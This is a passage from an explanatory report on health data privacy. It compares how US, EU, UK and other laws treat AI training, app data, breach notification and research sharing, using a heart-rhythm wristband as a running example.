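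Average accuracy can hide poor results for small groups. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, found that most medical studies of fairness tested only one privacy level, so they cannot show how each group's loss of accuracy grows as epsilon falls. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026), which is not specific to medicine, found that differential privacy reduced membership risk in every subgroup it tested. Accuracy stayed acceptable for most subgroups, but for some the model learned almost nothing. A hospital could therefore protect patients with a rare disease from exposure but have a model that fails to diagnose them. Before releasing a model, the hospital should check accuracy for each group at the epsilon it plans to use.

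Simpler measures can also reduce the risk, without guaranteeing privacy. A developer can train a smaller final layer, stop training sooner, remove duplicated text and identifiers, and return a plain answer instead of scores or embeddings. Federated learning, which trains a shared model without pooling the records, does not stop attacks on the finished model, and the updates that hospitals or phones send can also leak data. None of these steps removes patient data that a released model has already memorised, which matters more if the law treats the model itself as personal data.

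## Which United States rules cover a health app?

The United States has no general law on health data. Most consumer apps fall outside HIPAA and are subject instead to FTC oversight and the laws of their users' states. The wristband from the earlier example can fall under either HIPAA or the FTC and state rules.

### One band, two sets of rules

Before a cardiology department gives the band to a patient, it must sign a business associate contract with the maker, and the maker must sign another with its cloud host. That contract must state what the host may do with the data and require the host to safeguard them, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *HHS Releases Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing*. Failing to sign these contracts is itself a violation. In 2016, Oregon Health & Science University paid $2.7 million to settle a case over failings that included storing more than 3,000 patients'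 data with a cloud company that had signed no such contract.

If the patient buys the band in a shop, HIPAA requires none of these contracts. When the patient sends a recording to a cardiologist, HIPAA covers the hospital's copy but not the maker's.

HIPAA also gives patients a right to copies of their records, including through an app they choose. Under HHS guidance, HIPAA stops protecting a copy once it reaches an app that does not work for the hospital, and the hospital is not liable if the app later leaks it. The hospital can warn the patient about the risks, but it cannot refuse the request just because the app will share the records for research or store them unencrypted. HIPAA Guide's *New HIPAA Regulations 2026* describes one exception, for a hospital that can show that connecting to the app would endanger its own systems.

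| | Band from a cardiology department | Same band from a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Main federal law | HIPAA | FTC Act and Health Breach Notification Rule |
| Federal enforcer | HHS Office for Civil Rights | FTC |
| Training the maker's own product on identifiable recordings | Usually needs the patient's written authorisation | Allowed under federal law unless the maker misleads or unfairly harms customers |
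| Right to a copy | Yes, from the hospital | No general federal right, though some states give one |
| Who must hear about a breach | The patient, HHS and sometimes the media | The customer, the FTC and sometimes the media |

### Training a model on hospital data

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), HIPAA's Privacy Rule governs how organisations use and disclose health information, what rights patients have and what administrative safeguards organisations need. A hospital can use records for treatment, payment and its own "health care operations" without asking the patient. Running a rhythm model on a patient's recording to guide their care counts as treatment.

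A hospital that trains a model on patient data to improve its own care can usually treat the training as health care operations, which include quality improvement. If the main aim is to produce generalisable knowledge, the training is research, and the hospital needs each patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board.

A maker that uses the hospital's recordings to improve a detector it sells to everyone is serving its own purpose. With narrow exceptions, a business associate contract cannot let a contractor do anything with patient data that the hospital itself could not. Makers usually get around this with a clause that lets them de-identify the recordings, because HIPAA does not restrict de-identified data. A contractor needs the hospital's permission to do this, so a hospital that doesn't want its patients' data to train commercial models can strike out that clause. The clause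 matters more for heart signals than for most records, because an ECG can identify a patient even without a name.

### Security requirements that HHS has postponed

HIPAA's Security Rule covers electronic records and applies directly to cloud hosts as well as hospitals. It requires organisations to assess their risks and choose suitable safeguards. Encryption, for example, is "addressable", which means an organisation can go without it if it documents why encryption would be unreasonable and adopts an equivalent measure where one is reasonable.

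In January 2025, HHS proposed replacing much of that discretion with fixed requirements, including encryption, a second login step, separation of networks and yearly compliance audits. It planned to finish the rule in May 2026 but has moved the target to July 2027. The law firm Alston & Bird, in *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026), takes the new date as a sign that HHS will probably finish the rule in some form. The EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic health record systems, is less sure that the final rule will resemble the proposal, because the Trump administration favours deregulation.

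The association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) describes the main objections in more than 4,700 public comments. Many commenters found HHS's estimate of two hours for a yearly audit absurd. The association estimated the total work for a single record-system developer at over 12,700 hours. Most of the requirements would apply 180 days after the rule took effect, but the association wants at least 18 months for the hardest ones. In November, it also objected that the proposal would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any (*HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"*, 2026).

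The association's members would bear some of these costs, so its estimates are not neutral, but it accepts the need for an update. It also concedes that the delay has a downside, since attacks have continued. The proposal would have required the second login step that Change Healthcare's portal lacked in 2024.

### Faster transfers to apps outside HIPAA

HHS postponed the security rule but finished a revised Privacy Rule that makes records easier to move. It published the revision on 19 November 2026, and hospitals must comply by 19 July 2027 (Hellman, 2026, *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*). They will have 15 days instead of 30 to answer a patient's request for records. They can still extend that once by up to 30 days, so the longest permitted wait falls from 60 days to 45.

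Hospitals must send records through a "personal health application" when they can readily do so, and cannot charge for it. They cannot require unreasonable identity checks, such as a notarised form, when a simpler one is practical. A patient's right to have a hospital send a copy to someone else, such as a lawyer, is narrower. HHS says a 2020 court order limits it to electronic copies from an electronic health record.

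In *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, Pennic (2026) explains that a personal health application is one that a consumer directs and no hospital, insurer or business associate manages. By this definition, the apps that gain easier access to records are outside HIPAA.

The revision supports a wider federal campaign to make health records easier to share and apps easier to use. The agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, announced this effort with technology and health companies on 30 July 2025 (Physicians Practice, *HHS HIPAA updates*, 2025). Amazon, Apple, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that pledged to take part. Medicare's App Library offers the kind of tools that the new rule covers.

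Paula Stannard, who heads the HHS Office for Civil Rights, said she was "convinced" that the revised rule would improve data sharing and care coordination, according to *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026). *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (Health Data Management, 2026) describes two health-technology figures who welcomed the changes but wanted HHS to go further, with simpler identity checks and records that AI can use. One was Kristen Valdes, the founder of b.well, which fetches medical records for ChatGPT and stands to gain from easier access.

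The new rule also benefits patients. Someone with atrial fibrillation who sees three specialists could collect all their notes in one place within weeks, at no cost. But the rule adds no privacy duties for the app that receives the notes. From July 2027, records will therefore leave HIPAA's protection faster, probably before HHS has decided whether to strengthen security at the hospitals that send them.

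### What the FTC can punish

The FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

The FTC's deception and unfairness tests generally don't require a company to ask permission before it collects health data or trains a model on them. If the wristband's maker promises never to train on customers' recordings and then does so, the FTC can sue for deception. If the maker instead discloses the training clearly and prominently in its privacy policy, the FTC would have to prove unfairness, which is usually harder.

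The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the Act, which helps explain why Flo's 2021 settlement included no fine. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ended the agency's most direct way to win refunds in federal court. However, the FTC can seek civil penalties the first time a company breaks certain specific rules.

The Health Breach Notification Rule is the most important of these rules for health apps. A 2009 statute required the FTC to write it for companies outside HIPAA, according to a 2024 statement by Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair. Under the rule, a company that holds people's personal health records must notify those people, the FTC and sometimes the media about a breach. For years the FTC did not enforce the rule, and many app makers did not think it applied to them.

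In its 2021 *Statement of the Commission On Breaches by Health Apps*, the FTC interpreted the Health Breach Notification Rule to cover apps that could draw information from several sources, such as what a user typed and what a fitness tracker sent. Sharing health data without the user's authorisation also counted as a breach, even if no hacker was involved. The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, against GoodRx. In 2024 it amended the rule to codify the 2021 statement, according to Carlton Fields' *4 Tips for Health Tech Apps*.

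The wristband's maker is probably covered, because its app combines sensor readings with details the wearer enters. An AI assistant that connects to medical records and a fitness tracker is probably covered too, though CyberScoop's *FTC rescinds policy statement requiring health apps to notify customers* reports that experts see gaps in how the rules apply to AI companies.

### Why some headlines said the rule was gone

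On 9 September 2026, the FTC withdrew the 2021 policy statement but left the breach notification rule in place. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law but, unlike a rule, has no legal force. Law360's headline, *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*, wrongly suggested that the FTC had repealed the rule. The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* gives three reasons: the statement had brought little benefit, the 2024 amendment had superseded it, and the administration wanted to reduce informal guidance. An FTC spokesperson told CyberScoop that the 2024 rule still covers health apps, and the site updated its story on 11 September to clarify this.

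The rule's legal basis for covering apps is less secure than its text suggests. It protects information that a health care provider has created or received, so it covers apps only if their developers count as health care providers. The FTC says they do because they supply health care services. In a 2024 dissent, FTC Commissioner Melissa Holyoak argued that this reads the statute too broadly. The statute lists two kinds of medical provider and then "any other person" who furnishes health care, which she took to mean people similar to the first two.

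Andrew Ferguson, who joined that dissent, was chair of the FTC when it withdrew the 2021 statement. The FTC now relies on the rule, which he voted against. It could still repeal the rule through a new rulemaking, or a court could accept Holyoak's argument in a case brought by an app maker.

### Washington, Nevada and New York

Some states have gone further than federal law. *Beyond HIPAA* (Geoghegan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), a report from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, cites Washington's My Health My Data Act as an example of strong protection for data outside HIPAA. Most of the Act took effect on 31 March 2024. It covers vital signs, symptoms and diagnoses, as well as health information that a company infers from other data, such as a pregnancy that a shop guesses from someone's purchases.

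A company can collect the data it needs to provide a service the customer asked for. It needs consent to collect data for any other purpose, and separate consent to share data. The wristband's maker would therefore not need further consent to check a wearer's rhythm, but would probably need it to train a new product on the recording. Selling the data requires a signed authorisation that expires after a year. Customers can have their data deleted. They can also sue the company themselves, which HIPAA does not allow.

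The Act could also protect people outside Washington. It covers anyone whose health data a company collects in the state, and it defines collecting to include processing. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud companies, have their headquarters there. The state's attorney general has said that storing data in Washington does not by itself bring an out-of-state company under the Act, but it is less clear whether running a model on the data there does.

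Nevada's law took effect on the same day and has similar consent rules, but it covers only data that a company uses to identify someone's health status. Only the state can enforce it, so customers cannot sue under it. About twenty states have general privacy laws, most of which require consent for sensitive data such as diagnoses. The definitions vary, and many of the laws exempt smaller companies.

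New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in January 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December after businesses objected that it was too broad. The bill would have required companies to get authorisation for any use of health data that was not strictly necessary for a listed purpose, and they could not have asked for it until at least 24 hours after a customer signed up. Penalties could have reached 20% of a company's revenue from New York consumers.

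### When the government asks for the data

HIPAA permits a hospital to give records to the police in response to a court order, a warrant or a grand jury subpoena. It also permits this in response to an administrative subpoena, which an agency issues without a judge, if the request is relevant, specific and limited and de-identified data would not meet the need. In a private lawsuit, a lawyer's subpoena is not enough by itself. The hospital also needs assurance that the requesting party has tried to notify the patient or has sought a court order protecting the records.

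In 2024, HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule to Support Reproductive Health Care Privacy* barred hospitals and insurers from disclosing records sought to investigate or punish people over lawful reproductive care, as ADA News' *HIPAA rule supports reproductive health care privacy* explains. A federal judge in Texas struck down most of the rule in June 2025, so HIPAA's ordinary disclosure conditions apply again.

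The following month, the US Justice Department said it had sent more than 20 subpoenas to doctors and clinics that provide gender-related care to minors. In September 2025, a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the one sent to Boston Children's Hospital. Hospitals can therefore resist such demands, but they may have to go to court.

HIPAA's conditions do not apply to a consumer app. A company that receives a valid subpoena must comply or ask a court to narrow it, and in many cases no federal law requires it to tell the customer. The Supreme Court long held that people lose constitutional protection for information they give to a company. In 2018, it made an exception for location history held by phone companies, but whether that exception covers heart rates or period dates is unsettled. Government agencies can also buy data from brokers without a subpoena.

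Geoghegan and colleagues argue that fear of this kind of access leads people to delay care, especially where states have made some treatments a crime. A company can limit its exposure by keeping less data, because it cannot hand over a recording it has already deleted.

### Should Congress pass a general law?

Geoghegan and colleagues want Congress to pass a general privacy law that would limit companies to collecting, using and keeping the data they need to provide what a person asked for. They also want a ban on selling health data. Their main argument is that HIPAA protects a narrow category of information well, but most health-related data now fall outside it.

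The wristband records equally sensitive data whether it came from a hospital or a shop. The new access rule strengthens the argument for a general law by sending more hospital records to apps outside HIPAA. Such a law would also help people in states without strong laws, who now depend mainly on companies keeping their promises.

One argument against a general law is that health data are hard to define. Washington's attorney general had to explain that buying toilet paper does not normally produce health data, but that an app tracking someone's digestion does. A broad definition can raise costs for businesses that pose little risk, and small companies have fewer staff to handle the extra work.

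A strict limit could also slow medical progress. Makers improve their detectors by pooling many customers' recordings, which isn't strictly necessary to give one wearer a rhythm check. Lawmakers could allow training with consent, but the model could then be less accurate for people who refuse, since they may differ from those who agree.

Some supporters of privacy laws worry that a weak federal law would override stronger state ones. Washington residents, for example, could lose their right to sue under state law. Disputes over whether to override state laws and allow private lawsuits helped stall general privacy bills in Congress in 2022 and 2024.

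Narrower bills avoid some of these problems. In November 2025, Senator Bill Cassidy introduced a bill that would create privacy and security standards for health data that apps and wearables hold outside HIPAA. In June 2026, lawmakers proposed banning the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*, 2026).

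A ban that covered only data sales would miss much of the sharing that the FTC has challenged. Hims & Hers allegedly sent customers' data to Meta to target its own adverts, and Meta did not buy the data. Whether a ban covered this would depend on how it defined a sale. Washington State's definition includes exchanging data for anything of value, which could cover better-targeted adverts. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

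## Which rules apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom and elsewhere?

A European who buys the wristband in a shop has legal protection that an American customer lacks. The GDPR applies to consumer apps as well as hospitals, and to makers outside the EU that offer their products to people there. It also bans the processing of health data, a "special category" of data under the regulation, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies.

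Health data is a broad category that includes both the label "possible atrial fibrillation" and the pulse waves the maker analysed to produce it. In 2024 the EU's highest court held that a customer's orders from an online pharmacy are health data even when the medicines need no prescription.

### The wristband under the GDPR

For every use of a recording, the controller needs a lawful basis, which the GDPR requires for any personal data, and one of the exceptions for special categories. The usual pairings for the wristband look like this:

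| Use of the recording | Likely lawful basis | Likely exception |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital checks its patient's rhythm | The hospital's public task | Providing health care under a duty of secrecy |
| The maker checks a customer's rhythm | Its contract with the customer | Explicit consent |
| The maker trains a new detector | Consent or the maker's legitimate interests | Explicit consent, or research that EU or national law provides for |
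| The maker targets adverts by heart condition | Consent | Explicit consent |

European and US law differ most in the third row. A US maker outside HIPAA can generally train on customers' recordings if it doesn't mislead them. In Europe, the maker needs an exception as well as a legitimate business interest in a better detector, and for a commercial product that usually means asking each customer for consent.

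The maker must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts processing data, because it will process health data on a large scale. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and sets out the risks to wearers and the measures that will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the maker must consult the regulator before going ahead.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the decision relies on health data, the controller needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A warning on the wearer's phone probably doesn't count as such a decision. But in a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. So if a clinic gave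 appointments only to people whom the model flagged, the maker could be responsible for the clinic's refusals.

The controller must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the people affected is high, the controller must also tell them without undue delay. A cloud host that finds an intruder must alert the app maker without undue delay. HIPAA allows up to 60 days for notifying patients.

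### What regulators have punished

European regulators have mostly pursued the same kind of tracking that the FTC challenged at GoodRx and Hims & Hers. Finland's regulator fined the University Pharmacy €1.1 million in 2025 because tracking tools in its online shop had passed on data about customers' purchases. Norway also applies the GDPR, and its regulator announced in June 2025 that six websites had unlawfully shared visitors' data through tracking pixels. They included an online doctor's service and a crisis helpline for children. The regulator fined the helpline's operator 250,000 kroner (a little over €20,000) and reprimanded the others.

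In March 2025, the UK regulator fined Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service (NHS), £3.07 million for weak security. Attackers had entered its systems in 2022 through a customer account without a second login step and taken data on 79,404 people, including instructions for entering the homes of 890 people who received care there. The fine was the UK's first on a data processor, so a company that only handles data on a hospital's behalf can't assume that the hospital will bear the penalty.

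Italy came closest to addressing model training. In 2025 it fined Luka, the US company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly for failing to identify a lawful basis for processing users' data. It opened a separate inquiry into how the company had trained its model. Replika is not a medical product, but Luka promoted it as a way to improve users' mood.

These fines are far below the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. None concerned a health app that sent sensor data to a cloud model for analysis, so companies have few enforcement cases to learn from on the practice that matters most for the wristband.

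### The proposal to change the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as changes to the GDPR, the cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act that the Commission expects to save €5 billion by 2029. EU lawmakers have adopted the AI Act changes but not the GDPR ones.

The most disputed change was to the definition of personal data. The Commission wanted the GDPR to say that information is not personal for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if somebody else can. This was similar in direction to the court's ruling in EDPS v SRB, but the EU's data protection authorities objected that it went further than the ruling. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to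 White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Under this change, a research company that received coded heart recordings from the wristband maker could more easily have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it.

EU governments rejected the new definition in the position they agreed on 21 October. White reports that they kept the existing one and added standards for pseudonymisation instead. Their text would also let developers use sensitive data to train AI models, subject to safeguards. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), which announces the position, presents it as a simplification of the data, privacy and cyber-reporting rules. In late October the European Parliament had not settled its own position, and negotiations on a final text cannot begin until it does.

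The AI provisions may help health apps less than critics fear. The Commission's original version covered sensitive data that end up in a training set despite the developer's efforts to keep them out, such as a diagnosis mentioned on a web page. An app maker that deliberately trains on heart recordings would still need explicit consent or the research exception.

Critics disagree about which way the governments have moved. Rudl (2026) argues in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection") that the governments' position weakens privacy and opens personal data to AI training. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the governments are retreating from simplification and that the package has taken a step in the wrong direction.

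### When the app is a medical device

Whether software is a medical device in the EU depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. Software for diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease is a medical device, while software for fitness and general well-being is not. A fitness band can therefore contain both kinds, such as a sleep score for wellness and an atrial fibrillation detector for medical use.

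The test leaves room for a maker to avoid the rules through careful wording. A company could describe its rhythm feature as showing "heart patterns" without naming a disease, though regulators also look at its advertising and instructions. The problem is greater with general AI assistants, because a user can ask one to interpret an ECG even if its developer says it is not meant for diagnosis.

Device law classifies software by the harm a wrong result could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is "high-risk" if device law requires this independent assessment. The atrial fibrillation detector would normally be high-risk, but the sleep score would not.

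The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable training data, keep automatic logs, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. These duties apply in addition to the GDPR, so a maker could meet the AI Act's standards for training data and still lack permission to use the recordings.

Lawmakers have postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date applies to the wristband's detector, but device law already covers it.

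The rules may change again. The Commission has proposed a revision of the device rules that would also alter how the AI Act lists medical devices, according to *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (2026) from DG SANTE, the Commission's health department.

### Patients' access to their own records

The European Health Data Space regulation has been in force since March 2025 but applies in stages. One part gives patients more control over their medical records, and another requires organisations to share health data for research.

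People can already ask for their data under the GDPR, but the controller has a month to answer. The new regulation will give patients immediate, free access through an online service, where they can download their records, see who has opened them and ask for corrections. Countries may delay a distressing result until a clinician has explained it.

Patients will also be able to hide all or part of their records from health professionals, who will not see that anything is missing. Clinicians can override the restriction in an emergency, for example when a patient arrives unconscious.

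The right to move data between providers will be wider too, because it will also cover what a company infers about people. The GDPR right covers only what people provide and what a device observes about them. If a cardiology department supplied the band, the band's report of possible atrial fibrillation could move to another hospital with the ECG, in a common European format.

The stages run as follows, according to DG SANTE:

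| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's main technical rules and for countries to set up digital health authorities |
| 26 March 2029 | Patients' access to summaries and electronic prescriptions; research access to most data, including data from medical devices and wellness apps |
| 26 March 2031 | Patients' access to images, test results and discharge reports; research access to genetic, clinical trial and some other data |
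| 26 March 2035 | Non-EU countries can apply to join the research network |

### Compulsory sharing for research and AI training

From 2029, the European Union's regulation requires "health data holders" to hand over data, including data from wellness apps, when an official health data access body has approved a request for it. The wristband's maker is the holder if it sells the band to consumers, but if a hospital supplies the band, the hospital is the holder because the maker is only its processor.

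Companies with fewer than ten employees and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets are exempt from this duty unless their country decides otherwise. Makers with no establishment in the EU are also exempt, even though the GDPR may apply to them. A maker also doesn't have to share recordings that stay on the wearer's device and that it cannot access. This gives companies a reason to keep data there, which works against the regulation's aim of making more data available. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, countries may also impose stricter conditions on wellness data.

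A company that wants the recordings would go through these steps:

1. It applies to the health data access body, stating which data it needs and why.
2. If the body issues a permit, the maker has three months to supply the data, or up to six in justified cases.
3. The maker or the access body removes names and other direct identifiers.
4. The company analyses the data inside a secure processing environment, a computer system that only the people named in the permit can enter and that logs what they do.
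5. The access body checks anything the company wants to take out and releases only non-personal data.
6. The company publishes its results within 18 months of finishing.

Businesses can apply for permits. DG SANTE counts training algorithms for use in health care as research, whether a university or a company does it. According to the European Parliament, permits cannot cover advertising, decisions about job offers, or refusing someone insurance or credit.

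A user who tries to re-identify someone, or who removes personal data from the environment, can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. A holder that fails to supply data can be fined up to half that. Access bodies can also exclude offenders from the system for up to five years.

These rules are much stricter than the terms under which hospitals and apps often share de-identified files today. Users cannot take the records away, which should prevent accidents like the UK Biobank leak if the checks on downloads work.

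Trained models make those checks harder. An official can see that a table of averages names nobody, but cannot spot traces of patients by looking at a neural network's parameters. The access body has to decide whether the model is anonymous before the company can take it away. It could ask for results from the membership attacks described earlier, or require training with differential privacy.

### Should patients have to opt out?

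The regulation does not require patients' consent for this sharing. Anyone can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can later reverse the choice. The Commission's original 2022 proposal did not include a right to opt out.

An opt-out affects only permits issued after it, so a company that already has the data can keep using it. DG SANTE explains that removing people midway would make it impossible to repeat and check an analysis. Countries can still let public health bodies use data from people who have opted out, but only for important public purposes and when they cannot get the data in time by other means.

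The opt-out also covers only data held in the country that provided the care, according to *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026). A Belgian who has also had treatment in France would need to opt out in both countries. Apps complicate this further because the maker may be established in a country the user has never visited.

Another gap in the opt-out affects coded data. If a holder has replaced names with codes and cannot match its records to the list of people who have opted out, it does not have to collect names again to do so. The access body may be able to match them, but if it cannot, the data are included. A patient could then be unable to withdraw an ECG because it has no name attached, even though someone with a named ECG from the same patient could still recognise it.

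The main argument for an opt-out is that it produces more complete data. People who sign up for research tend to differ from those who don't, for example in age, education and health. A rhythm detector trained only on volunteers could work less well for everyone else. Asking millions of people for consent to each project would also be slow, and many would never reply. The secure environment and the ban on harmful uses are meant to make up for the lack of consent.

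The argument against an opt-out scheme is that people who have never heard of it have not agreed to anything. People who are seriously ill, don't speak the national language or rarely go online may be among the least likely to find the opt-out. Patients might also hold back information from a doctor if they think companies will later analyse it. In England in 2021, more than a million people opted out of NHS data sharing in about a month after learning of a plan to collect records from family doctors, and the government put the plan on hold.

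From 2029, the rule would also let a competitor with a permit train a commercial detector on wristband customers' recordings without asking them, although the wristband's maker would usually need their explicit consent to do the same. The competitor would work under much tighter controls, but customers who had refused the maker might not see why those controls mattered.

More detailed opt-out options would answer some of these objections. Someone may be happy for a university to use their records but not a technology company, and a single opt-out forces them to accept or refuse both. Misek and colleagues point out that countries can offer more detailed options, though these would be harder to explain and enforce. The case for an opt-out system is much stronger in a country that clearly tells people they can opt out and makes it easy to do so.

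### Labels for wellness apps

The regulation also creates a label for wellness apps that can send data to a patient's medical record. Before an app can send sleep or pulse readings to a hospital system, the user must agree and choose which types of data it sends and when.

The label could easily mislead buyers. Makers issue it themselves, and it is valid for up to three years. It confirms that the app meets technical requirements for exchanging data and keeping logs, but it doesn't cover whether the readings are accurate or whether the maker shares data with advertisers. Authorities must check that labelled apps comply, and a public database will list them. Apps that don't claim to connect to medical records need no label.

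### The UK after the Data (Use and Access) Act

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, so the wristband's maker still needs a lawful basis and an exception there. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened some other rules. Most of its data protection changes took effect in February 2026.

Three of them matter for health apps. Scientific research now expressly includes commercial research that can reasonably be described as scientific, and people can consent to a broad area of research when its exact purposes are not yet known. A maker could therefore ask wearers to agree to "research on heart rhythm" without describing every project. Not all product development would count as scientific research, though, and the maker must still protect participants with suitable safeguards.

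The Act also made it easier for companies to let software take important decisions alone, as long as people can challenge the result and have a human review it. The stricter rule still applies to decisions that use health data, so the change would make little difference to an app that refused people treatment based on their heart readings.

The third change raises the maximum fine under the UK's rules on cookies and similar tools from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, the same as for serious breaches of the UK GDPR. A health app that uses an advertising kit without permission could now face a fine up to that limit.

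In December 2025, the European Commission renewed its decisions that UK law protects personal data well enough for it to move freely from the EU to the UK. The decisions last until December 2031. The Commission could withdraw them if the UK loosened its rules much further, which would affect any British app with European customers.

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act or Health Data Space. In England, patients can opt out of the use of their confidential NHS records for research and planning, but the opt-out does not cover the data a consumer app collects. Under the common-law duty of confidentiality, the NHS generally needs a patient's agreement or special legal approval to share identifiable information for purposes other than care.

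### How public health services choose apps

Medical device regulators check some of the apps that doctors recommend, but an app for managing appointments or recording mood may not be a medical device. Someone else then has to decide whether it is good enough, though patients may assume that an app is safe because their doctor recommended it.

NHS organisations in England assess health apps against criteria covering clinical safety, data protection, security, compatibility with other systems and ease of use. Germany has stricter rules for apps that doctors prescribe and public insurers pay for. The federal medicines and devices agency must approve each app. Developers may not use patients' data for advertising, and they must process it in Europe or in a country whose data protection the European Commission has accepted.

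Privacy International's *Is Your Doctor an App Now?*, published on 26 November 2026, reviews how health systems in India, Indonesia, Thailand and the UK assess such tools. Privacy International, a campaign group, wrote it with C-HELP, an Indian centre for health law, and Just Treatment, a British patients' group. They want privately made tools to be assessed more fully before public health services adopt them, including for safety, clinical benefit, value for money, ethics and effects on inequality. They also want health services to update their decisions as products change.

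They argue that health services under pressure to save money may favour tools that are cheap and quick to introduce, while the companies behind them want data and growth. An official recommendation then leads patients to trust those companies as they trust their doctors. An earlier article, Privacy International's *Whose business is your healthcare?*, makes the same argument about apps that are not medical devices. It says the full device process may be excessive for them but calls for some check on how they treat people and their data.

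The study reviews rules and procedures, so it can identify gaps in them but cannot measure how many patients have been harmed. Fuller assessment would also cost money, which would be hardest for small developers to afford. The case for it is strongest where a service asks patients to use an app instead of visiting a clinic, since they may have no real alternative.

### When data cross a border

If the wristband's maker is in Ireland and its cloud host is in Virginia, patient data leaves the EU, which the GDPR allows only if the data stays protected. Companies usually rely on either a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, or standard contract clauses together with an assessment of the destination's laws. Giving an engineer outside the EU remote access to personal data on a European server also counts as a transfer.

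The EU's highest court struck down two earlier arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, mainly because of US surveillance. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework replaced them in July 2023. US companies join by certifying that they follow its principles, and Europeans can complain about surveillance to a special US review court.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the framework, arguing among other things that the review court was not independent. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2025, and Latombe appealed. Much of the framework's protection comes from an executive order, which a US president can change without Congress. Companies that handle health data therefore often sign the standard clauses as well, in case the framework becomes invalid.

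Storing recordings in a European data centre does not fully protect them from US authorities if an American company runs it, because US law can require a company to produce data it controls abroad. In June 2025, a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never give French citizens' data to US authorities without the French authorities' agreement. He also said that this had never happened. If only the app's maker held the encryption key, stored recordings would be safe, but recordings would still be exposed while a model was processing them.

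The United States now restricts transfers in the other direction. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has limited access to Americans' sensitive data by China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and by companies and people linked to them. For health data, the rule applies to transactions involving more than 10,000 Americans within a year. Selling the data to any of these countries, companies or people is illegal. Hiring one of these companies as a cloud host is legal only if the US firm meets federal security requirements that keep the host from reading the data.

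The Justice Department's rule covers data even if a company has pseudonymised, de-identified or encrypted it. A de-identified file that a hospital may give to a domestic data broker under HIPAA could therefore be illegal to sell to a Chinese one. The department's approach fits the evidence on re-identification better than HIPAA's does, though its concern is foreign intelligence rather than patients' privacy.

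China's 2021 privacy law classes medical information as sensitive, and companies generally need separate consent to use it and again to send it abroad. A company that exports sensitive data on more than 10,000 people in a year must pass a government security assessment. Below that number, it can usually rely on a standard contract or a certificate.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no special category for health data, so a heart recording has the same status as a delivery address. Companies generally need consent, with exceptions such as medical emergencies, and can send data abroad unless the government has restricted the destination. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months, until May 2027, to comply with the main duties.

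## Does consent give patients real control?

In Europe, India and Washington State, an app maker that wants to train a new product on customers' heart recordings usually has to ask them first. In most of the United States, it only has to avoid misleading them. Either way, patients control their data only if they understand what the company wants to do with it and can refuse without losing something they need.

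### What the law counts as consent

Under the GDPR, a company relying on consent has to meet four conditions, and a fifth for health data. The wristband's maker would have to do the following:

| Consent must be | What the maker has to do |
|---|---|
| Specific | Ask separately about each purpose, so that one tick does not cover rhythm checks, adverts and model training |
| Informed | Explain in plain language who it is, what data it wants and why, and that wearers can change their minds |
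| Unambiguous | Have wearers take some action to agree; in 2019 the EU's highest court ruled out boxes that a company has ticked in advance |
| Freely given | Let wearers refuse without suffering for it |
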